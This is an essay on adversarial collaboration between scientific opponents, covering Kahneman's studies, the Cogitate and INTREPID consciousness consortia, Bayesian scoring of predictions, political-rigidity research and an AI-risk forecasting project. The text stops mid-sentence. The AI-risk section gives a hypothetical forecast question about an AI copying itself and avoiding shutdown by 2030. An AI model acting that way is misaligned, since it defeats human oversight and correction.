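Mellers and colleagues wrote that they still disagreed, but that a collaboration could succeed without agreement on theory. They judged success by whether the joint work yields surprising results, insightful discussion and testable hypotheses about what remains open. The 2001 collaboration meets that standard fairly easily. Nobody had anticipated the main finding, and Kahneman's explanation of it implied two testable predictions. A distracting task should bring the effect back in an experiment without fillers, and having people read the question aloud should weaken the effect in an experiment with fillers. Hertwig also accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman accepted that under some conditions people don't judge by resemblance.

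This standard is lenient, and the three published it in the same article as a result that had left them divided. Kahneman kept to it, though, and came to expect few participants to change their minds. All three of his experimental collaborations had produced messy results, with both sides making wrong predictions. He was disappointed at the time but later decided this was a good outcome, because an opponent pushes for the experiments most likely to expose flaws in your theory.

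## What happens when predictions agreed in advance fail?

Kahneman and Hertwig had no agreed interpretation of the result that surprised them both. The Cogitate Consortium, a much larger adversarial collaboration on two theories of consciousness, tried to reduce this risk by writing down in advance which results would count for and against each theory, and by having researchers committed to neither theory collect and analyse the data. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported that predictions approved by the proponents of each theory had failed. Both groups of proponents still defend their theories.

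Planning began in 2018, in a field where each camp had mostly tested its own theory. "We are not incentivized to kill our own ideas," Lucia Melloni, one of the consortium's leaders, told the New York Times (Zimmer, 2025).

### The two theories

Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France and his colleagues developed global neuronal workspace theory ("workspace theory" from here on). According to this theory, specialised parts of the brain process a great deal of information unconsciously, and we become conscious of some of it when the brain broadcasts it across a wide network. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important in this network. The broadcast starts with a sudden amplification of the signal, which Dehaene calls ignition.

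Giulio Tononi of the University of Wisconsin and his colleagues developed integrated information theory (IIT). They start from features that every experience seems to have, such as being unified and specific, and ask what kind of physical network could produce them. They conclude that its parts must affect one another so much that it can't be split without losing something. A quantity called phi measures this integration, and according to the theory, consciousness belongs to the part of the brain where phi is highest. Tononi's group thinks this is probably a region towards the back of the cortex, where neurons have dense local connections. On this view, the prefrontal cortex isn't necessary for consciousness.

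Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) compared the dispute to an old philosophical one over whether consciousness is about thinking, as Descartes held, or is better exemplified by a meditating yogi who isn't thinking.

Phi and the workspace are abstract and hard to test directly. The consortium therefore tested what the two camps had claimed about the brain: where conscious content is located, how long it lasts there, and which areas communicate. This made the experiment possible, but it also meant that either camp could give up a claim about the brain and keep its abstract theory.

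### What the consortium fixed in advance

*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan, and Dehaene, Tononi and Tononi's ally Christof Koch are among its authors. The proponents helped choose the experiment, the predictions and the brain regions, and approved the interpretation of possible outcomes, but they did not collect or analyse the data. A team of neutral researchers did the arbiter's job and most of the experimenter's, whereas in Kahneman's version a single arbiter held the data.

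In the experiment, participants watched a series of faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each on screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button when they saw one of two targets, such as a particular face. Every picture was easy to see. Half belonged to categories that didn't matter for the task, so the researchers could separate brain activity linked to seeing a picture from activity linked to responding to it.

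The 256 participants did this under one of three recording methods:

- 120 people had functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow and shows well where activity happens but is slow.
- 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the brain's magnetic fields and is fast but less precise about location.
- 34 were epilepsy patients whose doctors had already placed electrodes inside their skulls. Electrodes are fast and precise, but only where the doctors happened to put them.

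At least two laboratories collected data with each method. For fMRI and MEG, the team tuned its analysis on a third of the usable data, preregistered that analysis, and then ran it on the other two thirds. There were too few patients with electrodes to split the data this way.

The preregistration also ranked the predictions by how central they were to each theory. It treated the first prediction as non-critical for IIT because, in the view of IIT's proponents, that prediction concerned what an outside observer can read from brain activity, while IIT is about how a network affects itself.

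### Which predictions failed

| Question | IIT's prediction | Result for IIT | Workspace theory's prediction | Result for workspace theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where can one read what the person sees? | Best at the back, and adding the front doesn't help | Confirmed, but non-critical | Readable from the prefrontal cortex | Category yes, orientation mostly no |
| What happens while the picture stays on screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Passed, but not for orientation | Bursts in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appears and disappears | Failed: no burst at the end |
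| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout the experience | Failed | Prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | Failed on the agreed measure, found on another |

To answer the first question, the researchers trained a program to guess from brain activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object. With electrodes at the back of the brain, it was right more than 95% of the time. With prefrontal electrodes, it was right about 70% of the time, and only for a fraction of a second. A pass also required the program to tell which way the picture was facing, since that is part of what one sees. The program did this well with data from the back of the brain. With prefrontal data, it failed using electrodes or fMRI, and using MEG it was right 35% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Even that result may have been due to signal leaking from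 other areas.

The second question produced the clearest failure. Dehaene's side had predicted a second ignition when the picture vanished, because the person's experience changes from a picture to a blank screen. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. The analysis could detect this pattern, since it found it in 10 electrodes in visual areas, and the prefrontal cortex had responded strongly when the same pictures appeared.

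IIT passed the second test only narrowly. Of the 657 electrodes at the back, 25 stayed active for as long as the picture was there, and only 8 of the 53 that responded selectively to faces did so. Information about the direction of a face faded after half a second, but IIT only had to pass on one feature, so sustained information about a picture's category was enough. It's also not very surprising that some visual areas stay active while a picture is on screen, and several other theories imply it. Because participants saw every picture clearly, the experiment could not check whether the activity would also occur without consciousness. Ferrante and colleagues replied that they wanted to challenge the theories, and that a failure is harder to explain away when the signal is strong. That is a good reason to take the failures seriously, but it doesn't make the passes much stronger as evidence.

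Both theories failed the third test on the agreed measure. The team found some synchrony at the back of the brain, but it was brief and at lower frequencies than IIT's proponents had predicted. The team then tried a second measure because the first is sensitive to noise, and said openly that this was exploratory. The second measure showed the brief link to the prefrontal cortex that workspace theory had predicted, and still no sustained synchrony at the back. The change was reasonable, but if Dehaene had proposed it after seeing the first result, it would have looked like an attempt to save his theory.

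### How the proponents responded

The paper has three voices. The neutral team wrote the main discussion, and each camp wrote its own.

Melanie Boly, Koch and Tononi read the results as support for IIT's overall claim that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness. They counted the first prediction as a success, although it was non-critical. That success should add little support for IIT, because a failure would have done little to weaken the theory.

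They accepted that the third prediction had failed and gave several possible reasons. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for IIT, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. Small eye movements might have shifted the picture, so that different neurons responded to it later. They also objected that the team had included electrodes that didn't stay active throughout, contrary to the preregistered plan.

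These reasons aren't equally good. Nobody could have known beforehand where the patients' electrodes would be, and 12 is very few. But the low-frequency synchrony was brief too, so a prediction of sustained synchrony would also have failed at lower frequencies. On the choice of electrodes, the team reported similar results when it used only the activated ones.

Dehaene doesn't seem to have dropped ignition either. In his slides for a February 2026 lecture, *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente* (Dehaene, 2026), he still presented it as a key prediction of workspace theory. This is more reasonable than it may sound, because the experiment did find prefrontal responses when a picture appeared, although the claim that ignition also marks its disappearance failed. But the neutral team pointed out that the change to a blank screen is a change in what the person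 experiences, and workspace theory doesn't yet explain how the brain registers it.

Koch did concede a bet he had made with the philosopher David Chalmers in 1998, that neuroscientists would find the brain basis of consciousness within 25 years. According to Scientific American, the two used the inconclusive Cogitate results to settle the bet when the consortium first presented them in June 2023, and Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* reported that Koch lost. He could admit that the field had no answer without giving up his own theory.

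### The quarrel over IIT

The consortium had hoped to replace public fights with joint work, but it set off one of the worst fights in the field. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory of consciousness, was one of the journal's reviewers. In July 2023 he wrote that the consortium hadn't specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each theory, and the next month he posted his review online. In September, he and others published an open letter with 124 signatories that called IIT pseudoscience. They argued that the experiment hadn't tested the fundamental parts of the theory, and that IIT implies strange things, such as that plants might be slightly conscious.

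The signatories defended the letter in a commentary in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. Tononi and his colleagues answered that the letter "had much fervor and little fact".

Lau's complaint about location has some merit. The team defined the regions beforehand with the proponents' help, but the regions overlapped. The team assigned the inferior frontal sulcus, a groove in the prefrontal cortex, both to workspace theory and to an extended version of IIT's territory. In an exploratory analysis, the only electrode that came close to workspace theory's pattern of two bursts was in that groove.

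Lau also had a stake in the result. Ferrante and colleagues noted that the prefrontal failures count against some higher-order theories too, in which the brain must represent its own states for us to be conscious of them, and they cited a paper that Lau co-wrote. His objections may still be right. But a procedure that binds two camps does not bind supporters of a third theory, who can judge the result by standards they choose after seeing it.

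The letter and the experiment also addressed different questions. The critics thought IIT's foundations were unscientific, and no result about prefrontal electrodes could have settled that. The publicity around the experiment may have worried them more than its design, because testing IIT against a leading theory makes IIT look like one too.

### What a failed prediction counts against

Scientists almost never get a prediction from a theory alone. To get from integrated information theory to "the electrodes will show sustained synchrony", they must also assume that phi is highest at the back of the cortex, that causal links between neurons show up as synchrony, that the synchrony is in the chosen frequency range, and that there are enough electrodes in the right places. Philosophers call these auxiliary assumptions. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of these assumptions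 is wrong, but we can't work out which by logic alone. A theorist can therefore always keep the theory and blame an assumption.

*Methodological issues in consciousness research*, which criticizes adversarial collaboration as a whole, argues that long and expensive collaborations may not eliminate any theories, because scientists normally revise a theory when new evidence comes in. There are also too many theories of consciousness to test a few at a time. A 2021 survey counted 29, which makes 406 possible pairs. It also isn't clear how to weigh the results of different collaborations against each other. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) attributes the difficulty of eliminating theories more to the measurements than to vague or well-defended theories.

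Ferrante and colleagues had expected this. They wrote that theorists could respond to bad results by changing their claims about the brain while keeping the core of the theory, and that the results should help other researchers judge the theories better. They took their approach from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought that scientists rarely abandon the core of a theory after one failure, and that this is often sensible. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its repairs lead to new predictions and some come true, and degenerating if they only explain away each failure after it happens. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* (2024) likewise rejects the idea that an adversarial collaboration is a crucial experiment, one that by itself establishes one theory and refutes its rival.

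By this standard, the excuse about electrodes could still prove to be a good one. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice. Their coauthors include Koch, Tononi and Lionel Naccache, a longtime collaborator of Dehaene. The IIT camp had named the monkey recordings as a way to settle whether poor electrode coverage explained the missing synchrony. If recordings with more electrodes in the right areas also find no synchrony, poor coverage will no longer be a plausible explanation.

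Lakatos's standard has no deadline, so a theorist can always say that the next repair will be the productive one. The neutral team declined to give a verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves, while warning that people filter evidence through what they already believe. Readers who already have views must therefore decide how much a missing burst matters compared with missing synchrony. *The Consciousness of Neuroscience*, a commentary from late 2023, judged that IIT may not have won, but its rival "certainly did worse". Cogitate's preregistration ranked the predictions but had no formula for combining them, and Ferrante and colleagues wrote that the field urgently needs one.

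### INTREPID and the peripheral prediction

A second consortium, INTREPID, has a formula for dealing with failed predictions. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funds it as one of five such projects on consciousness. INTREPID compares IIT with two theories that treat the brain as an organ of prediction, active inference and neurorepresentationalism. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for two of its experiments, for which the consortium was already collecting data.

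According to the active inference theory, our conscious experience changes only when we actively sample the world, by moving our eyes or shifting our attention. The experiments use an illusion in which a still target at the edge of vision disappears from awareness because the pattern around it is moving. In one condition, participants move their eyes to where the target was. In the other, they keep their eyes still while the experimenters move the whole display, replaying an earlier eye movement so that the eye receives the same input. Participants press a button when the target reappears. If it doesn't reappear sooner when they move their eyes than when the display moves, that is strong evidence against the theory.

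Even this test only indirectly checks the theory's main claim, that conscious content can't change without active inference. Active inference covers so much of what the brain does that stopping it might require knocking people out. So the researchers test whether reducing it delays or prevents a change in conscious content.

The experiment is even further removed from the other two theories. Their proponents think that action can help change experience but isn't necessary. They need extra assumptions to predict anything here, and they predict, with low confidence, either no difference or a difference in the same direction. Robinson and colleagues openly acknowledge this problem. When every theory has to predict something about every experiment, the compromise can be a test that isn't central to any of them.

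INTREPID addresses this by running several experiments, each aimed mainly at one theory. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, for example, tests IIT's prediction that differences in connections between neurons distort the experience of space even where the neurons are inactive. The theory leads also recorded how confident they were in each prediction. Robinson and colleagues ask people not to judge the outcome until all the experiments are finished. That is fair, but it also lets everyone put off conceding anything for longer.

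### The Bayesian scheme

To combine the results, INTREPID plans to use a scheme by Andrew Corcoran, Jakob Hohwy and Karl Friston. Friston is also the theory lead for active inference, so one of the contestants helped to write the scoring rules, but the other leads registered their predictions knowing about the plan. The basic idea is Bayes' rule, written for two theories $T_1$ and $T_2$ and some data $D$:

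$$\frac{P(T_1 \mid D)}{P(T_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(T_1)}{P(T_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid T_1)}{P(D \mid T_2)}$$

The term on the left is the posterior odds, which is how much more probable the first theory is than the second after seeing the data. The first term on the right is the prior odds, the same comparison before seeing the data. The last term is the Bayes factor, the probability of the data if the first theory is true divided by their probability if the second is true. Priors appear only in the prior odds, so two people who disagree about the theories can agree on the Bayes factor.

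If both sides record their confidence in advance, evaluators can calculate how strongly the result favours one theory over the other. Suppose the active inference side is 90% confident that the target will reappear sooner with eye movements, and a rival says 60%. (These figures are invented.) If it does reappear sooner, the Bayes factor is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 in favour of active inference, which is weak evidence. If it doesn't, the factor is 0.1/0.4, or 4 to 1 against. The confident side has more to lose than to gain because its rival also thinks the target will probably reappear sooner. It could protect itself by saying 60% too, but then neither result would favour either theory.

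The same arithmetic shows how much doubt about auxiliary assumptions weakens the evidence from a failed prediction. Suppose a predicted signal will fail to appear 10% of the time if both the theory and the auxiliary assumptions are right, and 70% of the time if either is wrong. Someone who is 90% sure of the auxiliary assumptions should expect a failure 16% of the time if the theory is true ($0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.7$), so a failure is 4.4 times as likely if the theory is false. Someone who is 30% sure of them should expect a failure 52% of the time if the theory is true, so a failure is only 1.3 times as likely if the theory is false.

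A theorist whose prediction fails has a strong motive to decide that the auxiliary assumptions had always been doubtful. A number recorded beforehand lets readers see when this happens. IIT's proponents agreed in advance that missing synchrony would challenge their theory. If they had also said how sure they were that the electrodes could detect it, readers could tell how much of the later doubt was new. The trade officials could do the same with their recorded concessions. If the opponent of export controls writes down how much he would raise his score if other supplier countries were willing to join, he can't decide later that their willingness was a minor point.

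The scheme can't make up for the lack of an agreed Bayes factor, and it's easy to mistake other Bayes factors for the right one. Ferrante and colleagues reported factors of about 5 to 9 in favour of the prefrontal electrodes carrying no information about the direction of a face. Those factors compare "no information" with "some information". They don't make workspace theory 5 to 9 times less likely than IIT, because that comparison also depends on how likely it was, under workspace theory, that these electrodes would pick up the information. A Bayes factor between two theories also doesn't measure how either compares with a third. If both fail equally, the factor is 1 and the odds between them stay the same, even though both have become less likely relative to a theory that predicted the result.

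### Two opponents, one Bayes factor

Suppose Ada gives theory $T_1$ a probability of 90% and Ben gives it 20%, and both think that if $T_1$ is false, $T_2$ is true. They agree before the experiment that a certain signal is ten times as likely to be missing under $T_2$ as under $T_1$. The signal turns out to be missing.

| | Probability of $T_1$ before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability of $T_1$ after |
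|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90% | 9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 47% |
| Ben | 20% | 0.25 to 1 | 0.025 to 1 | 2.4% |

Both divided their odds by ten, as they had agreed. The gap between them shrank from 70 percentage points to 45, but they still disagree, since Ada thinks the question is close to a coin flip and Ben thinks it is almost settled. Another result of the same strength would bring them to about 8% and 0.2%. The gap in probability closes because both are moving towards zero. Ada's odds were 36 times Ben's at the start and will stay 36 times his after any amount of evidence, as long as they agree on its strength.

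The disagreement can also widen for a while. If Ben had started at 99% and Ada at 90%, the same result would have moved them to 91% and 47%, and the gap between them would have grown from 9 points to 43.

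## Do the opponents change their minds?

Ada and Ben both changed their views exactly as much as they had agreed to. Kahneman expected much less of real opponents, and said in his Edge lecture that "people don't change their minds". He thought we mostly believe what the people we love and trust believe and find reasons afterwards, so refuting those reasons does little to change the belief.

Daniel Kahneman used himself as an example. A chapter of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* relies on studies of behavioural priming, which claimed, for instance, that people walk more slowly after thinking about old age. When the replication crisis in psychology discredited most of these studies, he publicly retracted the chapter. But he couldn't think of any important opinion he had changed as a result.

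Kahneman was generalising from his own career and some classic experiments. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark asked other people who had tried the method.

### What the participants reported

In spring 2022 the researchers searched for published adversarial collaborations with new data. They added some that colleagues recommended, two that were nearly finished, and one that had failed because the opponents gave up on a joint paper and published separately. The resulting 18 projects included the goal-setting study by Latham and Erez and all three of Kahneman's experimental collaborations. The researchers contacted all 87 people involved, and 29 people from 13 projects replied, including three arbiters. Most filled in a ten-question survey. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

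Asked whether either side had shifted its priors by the end, about 34% of respondents said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave a complicated answer, which works out to 10, 7 and 12 people. Because the question covered both sides, a yes could mean that only the opponent had moved. Those who said yes reported either that both sides had moved about equally or that the opponent had moved towards them.

Because 58 of the 87 people didn't reply, the true share is very uncertain. It would be 11% if none of them would have reported a shift and 78% if all of them would have. The survey also had no record of what anyone believed before their project. As in the 1979 death penalty experiment, people's own reports of how far they moved may be wrong, and some who report no change may have moved without noticing.

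Nobody said that the results favoured the opponent's view over their own. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The results may really have been mixed. In Kahneman's collaboration with Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec on whether people regret actions more than inactions, he recalled that "everyone was wrong".
- People whose theories did badly may have been less likely to reply.
- People may have interpreted the results in their own favour, even with an opponent watching.

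Mixed results can't be the only reason opponents don't change their minds, because one participant said that the data had supported their model and that the other team had been slow to accept this. The other team either didn't reply or disagreed about who had won. Isch and colleagues kept the answers confidential, so readers can't compare the two sides of any project.

Five people complained that their opponent had moved too little given the evidence. Such complaints can be mistaken. Ben might call Ada stubborn because she still finds the theory far more likely than he does, even though she changed her mind as much as they had agreed she should. Unless opponents agree on a Bayes factor beforehand, they can't easily tell stubbornness from a difference in starting beliefs.

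The answers about effort are easier to believe. Most participants found the work harder than their other projects, largely because they had to argue over every choice of method. Some thought these arguments saved time in peer review. The sample leaves out people who gave up, so the typical attempt is probably even harder.

Most participants also rated the result as better than their other published work, and nobody rated it as worse. But they were grading their own papers after putting in extra effort, and the survey had no independent measure of quality. Most also reported little or no conflict, but a collaboration that ended in a serious quarrel would probably not have been published. Of the 29, 27 would take part again, 9 of them only under particular conditions, such as the right opponent. People who finish a collaboration are usually glad they did, but the survey is weaker evidence about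 two officials whose ministry has told them to work together.

The three arbiters described a busier job than Kahneman's rules suggest. They paused heated meetings, split opponents into separate email threads to negotiate, and kept chasing busy people. One blinded herself to the experimental conditions while she analysed the data and wrote up the results. An arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but added that "the results so far have not warranted that", since both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand.

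Tetlock and Clark have a stake in the answers, because they run a project that promotes adversarial collaboration, and one of the project's studies was in their sample.

### The Pennsylvania project

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting, had recommended adversarial collaboration for years without trying it. In January 2021 he sat on a panel about political bias in psychology with Cory Clark, a behavioural scientist who studies bias in research. They later founded the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania, as Berger recounts in *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off* (2022). By July 2022 it was running ten studies with several dozen researchers, and by September 2023 it had run about 15, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Adversarial collaboration’ makes feuding scholars work together* (2023).

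The Adversarial Collaboration Project bases its rules on Kahneman's and asks opponents to describe each other's positions in terms both sides accept. Like Kahneman, Clark has them name a possible result that would make them "at least slightly modify" their view. This commitment is weaker than it sounds because "slightly" could mean almost anything. A numerical commitment, like those INTREPID asked for, would be easier to check.

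One of the project's studies is directly relevant to the prior-agreement effect. One camp thought people judge information fairly well, and the other thought they judge it in whatever way protects their beliefs. Clark told Berger that people in the first experiment noticed differences in quality just as well when they didn't want to believe a claim as when they didn't care about it, but rated unwelcome information lower overall.

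Suppose the opponent and the supporter of export controls both read two memos in favour of controls, one well argued and one badly argued. On this account, the opponent might give them a 5 and a 2, and the supporter an 8 and a 5. The supporter scores each memo three points higher, but both officials prefer the well-argued memo by three points. If this holds for advice, a biased evaluator could still usefully compare two memos that reach the same conclusion, and his bias would matter most when the memos disagree. A brief description of one experiment is weak support for this, and the team was already designing a second.

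### Who thinks rigidly?

Psychologists have argued since 1950 about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested three views in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*. The first is that conservatism is associated with inflexible thinking. The second, the symmetry thesis, is that all political groups resist unwelcome information to a similar degree. The third is that people at both political extremes are more rigid than people in the middle, which is compatible with either of the others.

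The seven researchers included people who had published in favour of each view. To analyse the data, they chose a moderator who had not been first author of any paper supporting one of the three views. They listed 44 measures of rigidity from earlier research. Each opponent separately judged how good each measure was and whether it was mixed up with ideology, and then they met to discuss their judgements. They kept the only measure that everyone accepted, which was how far people shift their beliefs towards new evidence. Clark told Times Higher Education that the usual scales had been designed to make conservatives look more authoritarian.

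The researchers wrote 26 pairs of political claims, for example that Republicans are less tolerant of other ethnic groups and that Democrats are less tolerant of other political opinions. They tested the pairs on 2,012 Americans and kept those in which one claim appealed to liberals and the other to conservatives. As sources for the evidence, they picked universities that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally.

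In the main studies, each participant saw one claim from each pair and rated its accuracy from 0 to 100. They then read that research at a particular university supported it, and rated the claim again. The first study had 2,455 participants. The second had 3,726, including extra people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative, and presented the evidence as a blog post.

Most people moved towards the evidence. In the first study liberals moved by 20.4 points on average and conservatives by 17.7, and in the second study they moved by 14.7 and 12.8. Both gaps are about a tenth of a standard deviation. If you picked one liberal and one conservative at random, the liberal would have moved further only about 53% of the time. (Pooling the raw averages shrinks the gap to 0.9 points, close to the 0.05 standard deviations in the abstract, because most of the liberals were in the second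 study, where everyone moved less.)

The table shows the change in points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in conservatism or extremism. Negative numbers mean more rigidity, and brackets mark results that were not statistically significant.

| Measure | First study | Second study | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls self conservative, in general | −1.47 | −0.67 | −0.95 |
| Calls self conservative on social issues | −1.37 | −0.79 | −1.04 |
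| Calls self conservative on economic issues | (−0.63) | (−0.60) | −0.63 |
| Conservative attitudes to specific social issues | (0.86) | (−0.13) | (0.15) |
| Conservative attitudes to specific economic issues | (0.61) | (−0.32) | (−0.13) |
| Extreme in either direction, in general | −1.41 | −1.24 | −1.53 |
| Extreme on social issues | (−0.25) | −1.04 | −1.03 |
| Extreme on economic issues | (−0.45) | −1.49 | −1.34 |

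People who call themselves conservative were slightly more rigid, but people with conservative attitudes to specific issues, such as abortion, were not. Extremists were slightly more rigid than moderates, and the far right was often the most rigid group. On attitudes to economic issues, though, the liberal extreme was more rigid in the combined data. All of these effects are tiny. On the general scale, people who were "extremely conservative" moved about 3 points less than people who were "extremely liberal", and people at either end moved about 4 points less than people in the middle.

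All seven researchers agreed on these numbers, but not on which theory the numbers supported. They had not decided beforehand what difference would be large enough to matter, because they thought any cutoff would be arbitrary and earlier research, which used measures they had rejected, gave no clear benchmark. Someone who believes in the rigidity of the right can point out that the results leaned the same way in both studies and that no significant result showed liberals to be more rigid. A supporter of symmetry can reply that the differences are close to zero and that several measures show none at all. Clark, who had argued for symmetry, accurately told The College Fix in *Professors study disputes long standing claim conservatives are more rigid thinkers* that conservatives were more rigid only some of the time, and then only to a very small degree.

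This disagreement was predictable. In a sample of 6,181 people, even a very small difference can be statistically significant, so both sides could expect to find support in the results. If they had agreed beforehand to count a gap below 0.2 standard deviations, a common cutoff for a small effect, as symmetry, the result would have favoured symmetry. A supporter of the other view who thought a smaller gap was enough would have had to say so in advance. In *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom*, another adversarial collaboration on a political dispute, the researchers who expected students to discriminate against conservative views preregistered 20% as a problematic level of support for restrictions. They admitted that the figure was somewhat arbitrary, but nobody could change it after seeing the data.

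The vetoes may also have shaped the result. If conservatives really are more rigid, an accurate measure will correlate with conservatism, and a supporter of symmetry may suspect that it partly measures ideology. Requiring everyone to accept a measure therefore probably favours measures that show small differences. Bowes and colleagues wrote that other measures would almost certainly have given different results. The measure they accepted also has a problem, since a smaller shift isn't always a mistake. Someone who knows the subject well has good reason not to move 20 points after reading about one study.

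### Changed beliefs, narrower claims and better tests

Changed beliefs have the weakest support among the possible achievements of adversarial collaboration. Bowes and colleagues concluded that researchers, including themselves, may need to update their beliefs, but they did not report what each of them believed before and after. In a later collaboration on AI risk, neither camp changed its long-term estimates, according to the abstract on the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page. One project may be too little. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, a 2023 lecture, warns that one or two joint experiments will not resolve a debate that has lasted a decade. Some people in the survey did change their minds about published behavioural research, trusting it less after seeing how much depends on design choices.

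There is better evidence that the method produces narrower claims. The rigidity study replaced the claim that conservatives are rigid with the claim that there is a small difference on some measures. Kahneman distrusted expert intuition as much as the psychologist Gary Klein admires it, but after six or seven years they agreed on three conditions for trusting it. But Klein still enjoyed stories about bureaucratic rules that lead to stupid mistakes, and Kahneman still enjoyed watching smug experts fail.

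Some of this narrowing may come from having to write a paper together, because opponents can more easily agree on a cautious sentence than a bold one. A narrow claim can also miss the point. In a 2018 contest on the blog Slate Star Codex, one pair of opponents examined whether Islam is compatible with democracy by listing features of particular Muslim countries' institutions. The organiser thought that most people asking this want to know whether Islam is one reason for the lack of democracy in the Middle East, and called the entry "a really complete answer to a really boring question" (*Adversarial Collaboration Contest Results*, 2018).

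The strongest argument for adversarial collaboration is that it produces better tests, though most of the evidence is indirect. The arbiters in the survey could see which choices each team would have made on its own, and thought those choices would have led to confident and contradictory results. Breznau and Borjas describe a similar case in *Yes, Science Has a Political Bias Problem*. Breznau and his collaborators gave 73 research teams the same data and asked whether immigration reduces support for social programmes. The teams ran more than 1,200 statistical models. A quarter showed a reduction in support, 17% showed an increase, and more than half showed no clear effect. Borjas's reanalysis found that teams tended to choose methods that pushed the results towards their own opinions on immigration. The average skew was small, but only teams with strong views used the most slanted combinations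 of methods.

An opponent on the team would probably have objected to those combinations. But this doesn't show adversarial collaboration produces more accurate results, because nobody has randomly assigned some disputes to opponents working together and others to opponents working separately. Bowes and colleagues suggest checking whether joint studies find smaller effects than the opponents' earlier papers did. That would help, but smaller effects could also mean the opponents had vetoed every sensitive measure.

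Even a good test might not help the trade officials much. Tetlock told Berger that he was less confident about the method in high-stakes policy disputes, where people answer to political constituencies and may hold the two sides to different standards of proof. The supporter of export controls may need little evidence to favour a ban because he thinks letting the rival have the machines is much worse than losing the sales, while the opponent may weigh the two mistakes the other way round and demand a lot. Tetlock called such a standard "a moral rather than a scientific commitment", and said he wasn't sure how to get past it.

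## What can opponents agree on when no outcome will settle the matter soon?

In 2023, the year after Tetlock voiced these doubts, he and his colleagues tried adversarial collaboration on a dispute that nobody can settle for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Governments have to make AI policy long before then, much as the trade ministry has to decide next month whether to keep using its AI system. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

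The Institute had run into this disagreement in a 2022 tournament. AI experts there gave a median 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, gave a median of 0.38%. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers blamed the format, including the blogger Scott Alexander, who suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. The 2023 project therefore gave fewer people much more time on one question.

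### Eight weeks of argument

The Institute recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The concerned group had 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. The search for the concerned group began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

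In the main question, an existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A disaster that killed most people would not count if humanity recovered.

From April 1 to May 31, 2023, participants read background material, argued on a private forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks. On each call they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes together. The organisers moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum when discussion turned combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

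At the end, the median skeptic's forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Five skeptics had raised their forecasts and four had lowered them. The concerned group seemed to move somewhat towards the skeptics, with six people lowering their forecasts and none raising them, but three of the six attributed their change to the political response to AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and regulators were starting to react. Without a comparison group that followed the same news but skipped the discussions, nobody can tell how much the discussions contributed.

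### How the Institute scored a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Every two weeks the organisers turned about 11 of the most promising into precise questions, and participants spent around ten minutes on each. They considered four questions more carefully, for about an hour each.

For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of catastrophe if it was. The researchers worked out the remaining number, the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no, because a consistent forecaster's two conditional forecasts must average out to the current one. In the example Rosenberg and colleagues give, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that an AI system will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would put the risk at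 28% if that happened. If it doesn't happen, her forecast has to be

$$\frac{0.20 - 0.35 \times 0.28}{0.65} \approx 15.7\%$$

The Institute's first measure, value of information, is how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast. A question scores highly if a yes is reasonably likely and either answer would move the forecast a long way. With $U$ for the catastrophe and $c$ for the answer to the crux, this formula reproduces the Institute's figures:

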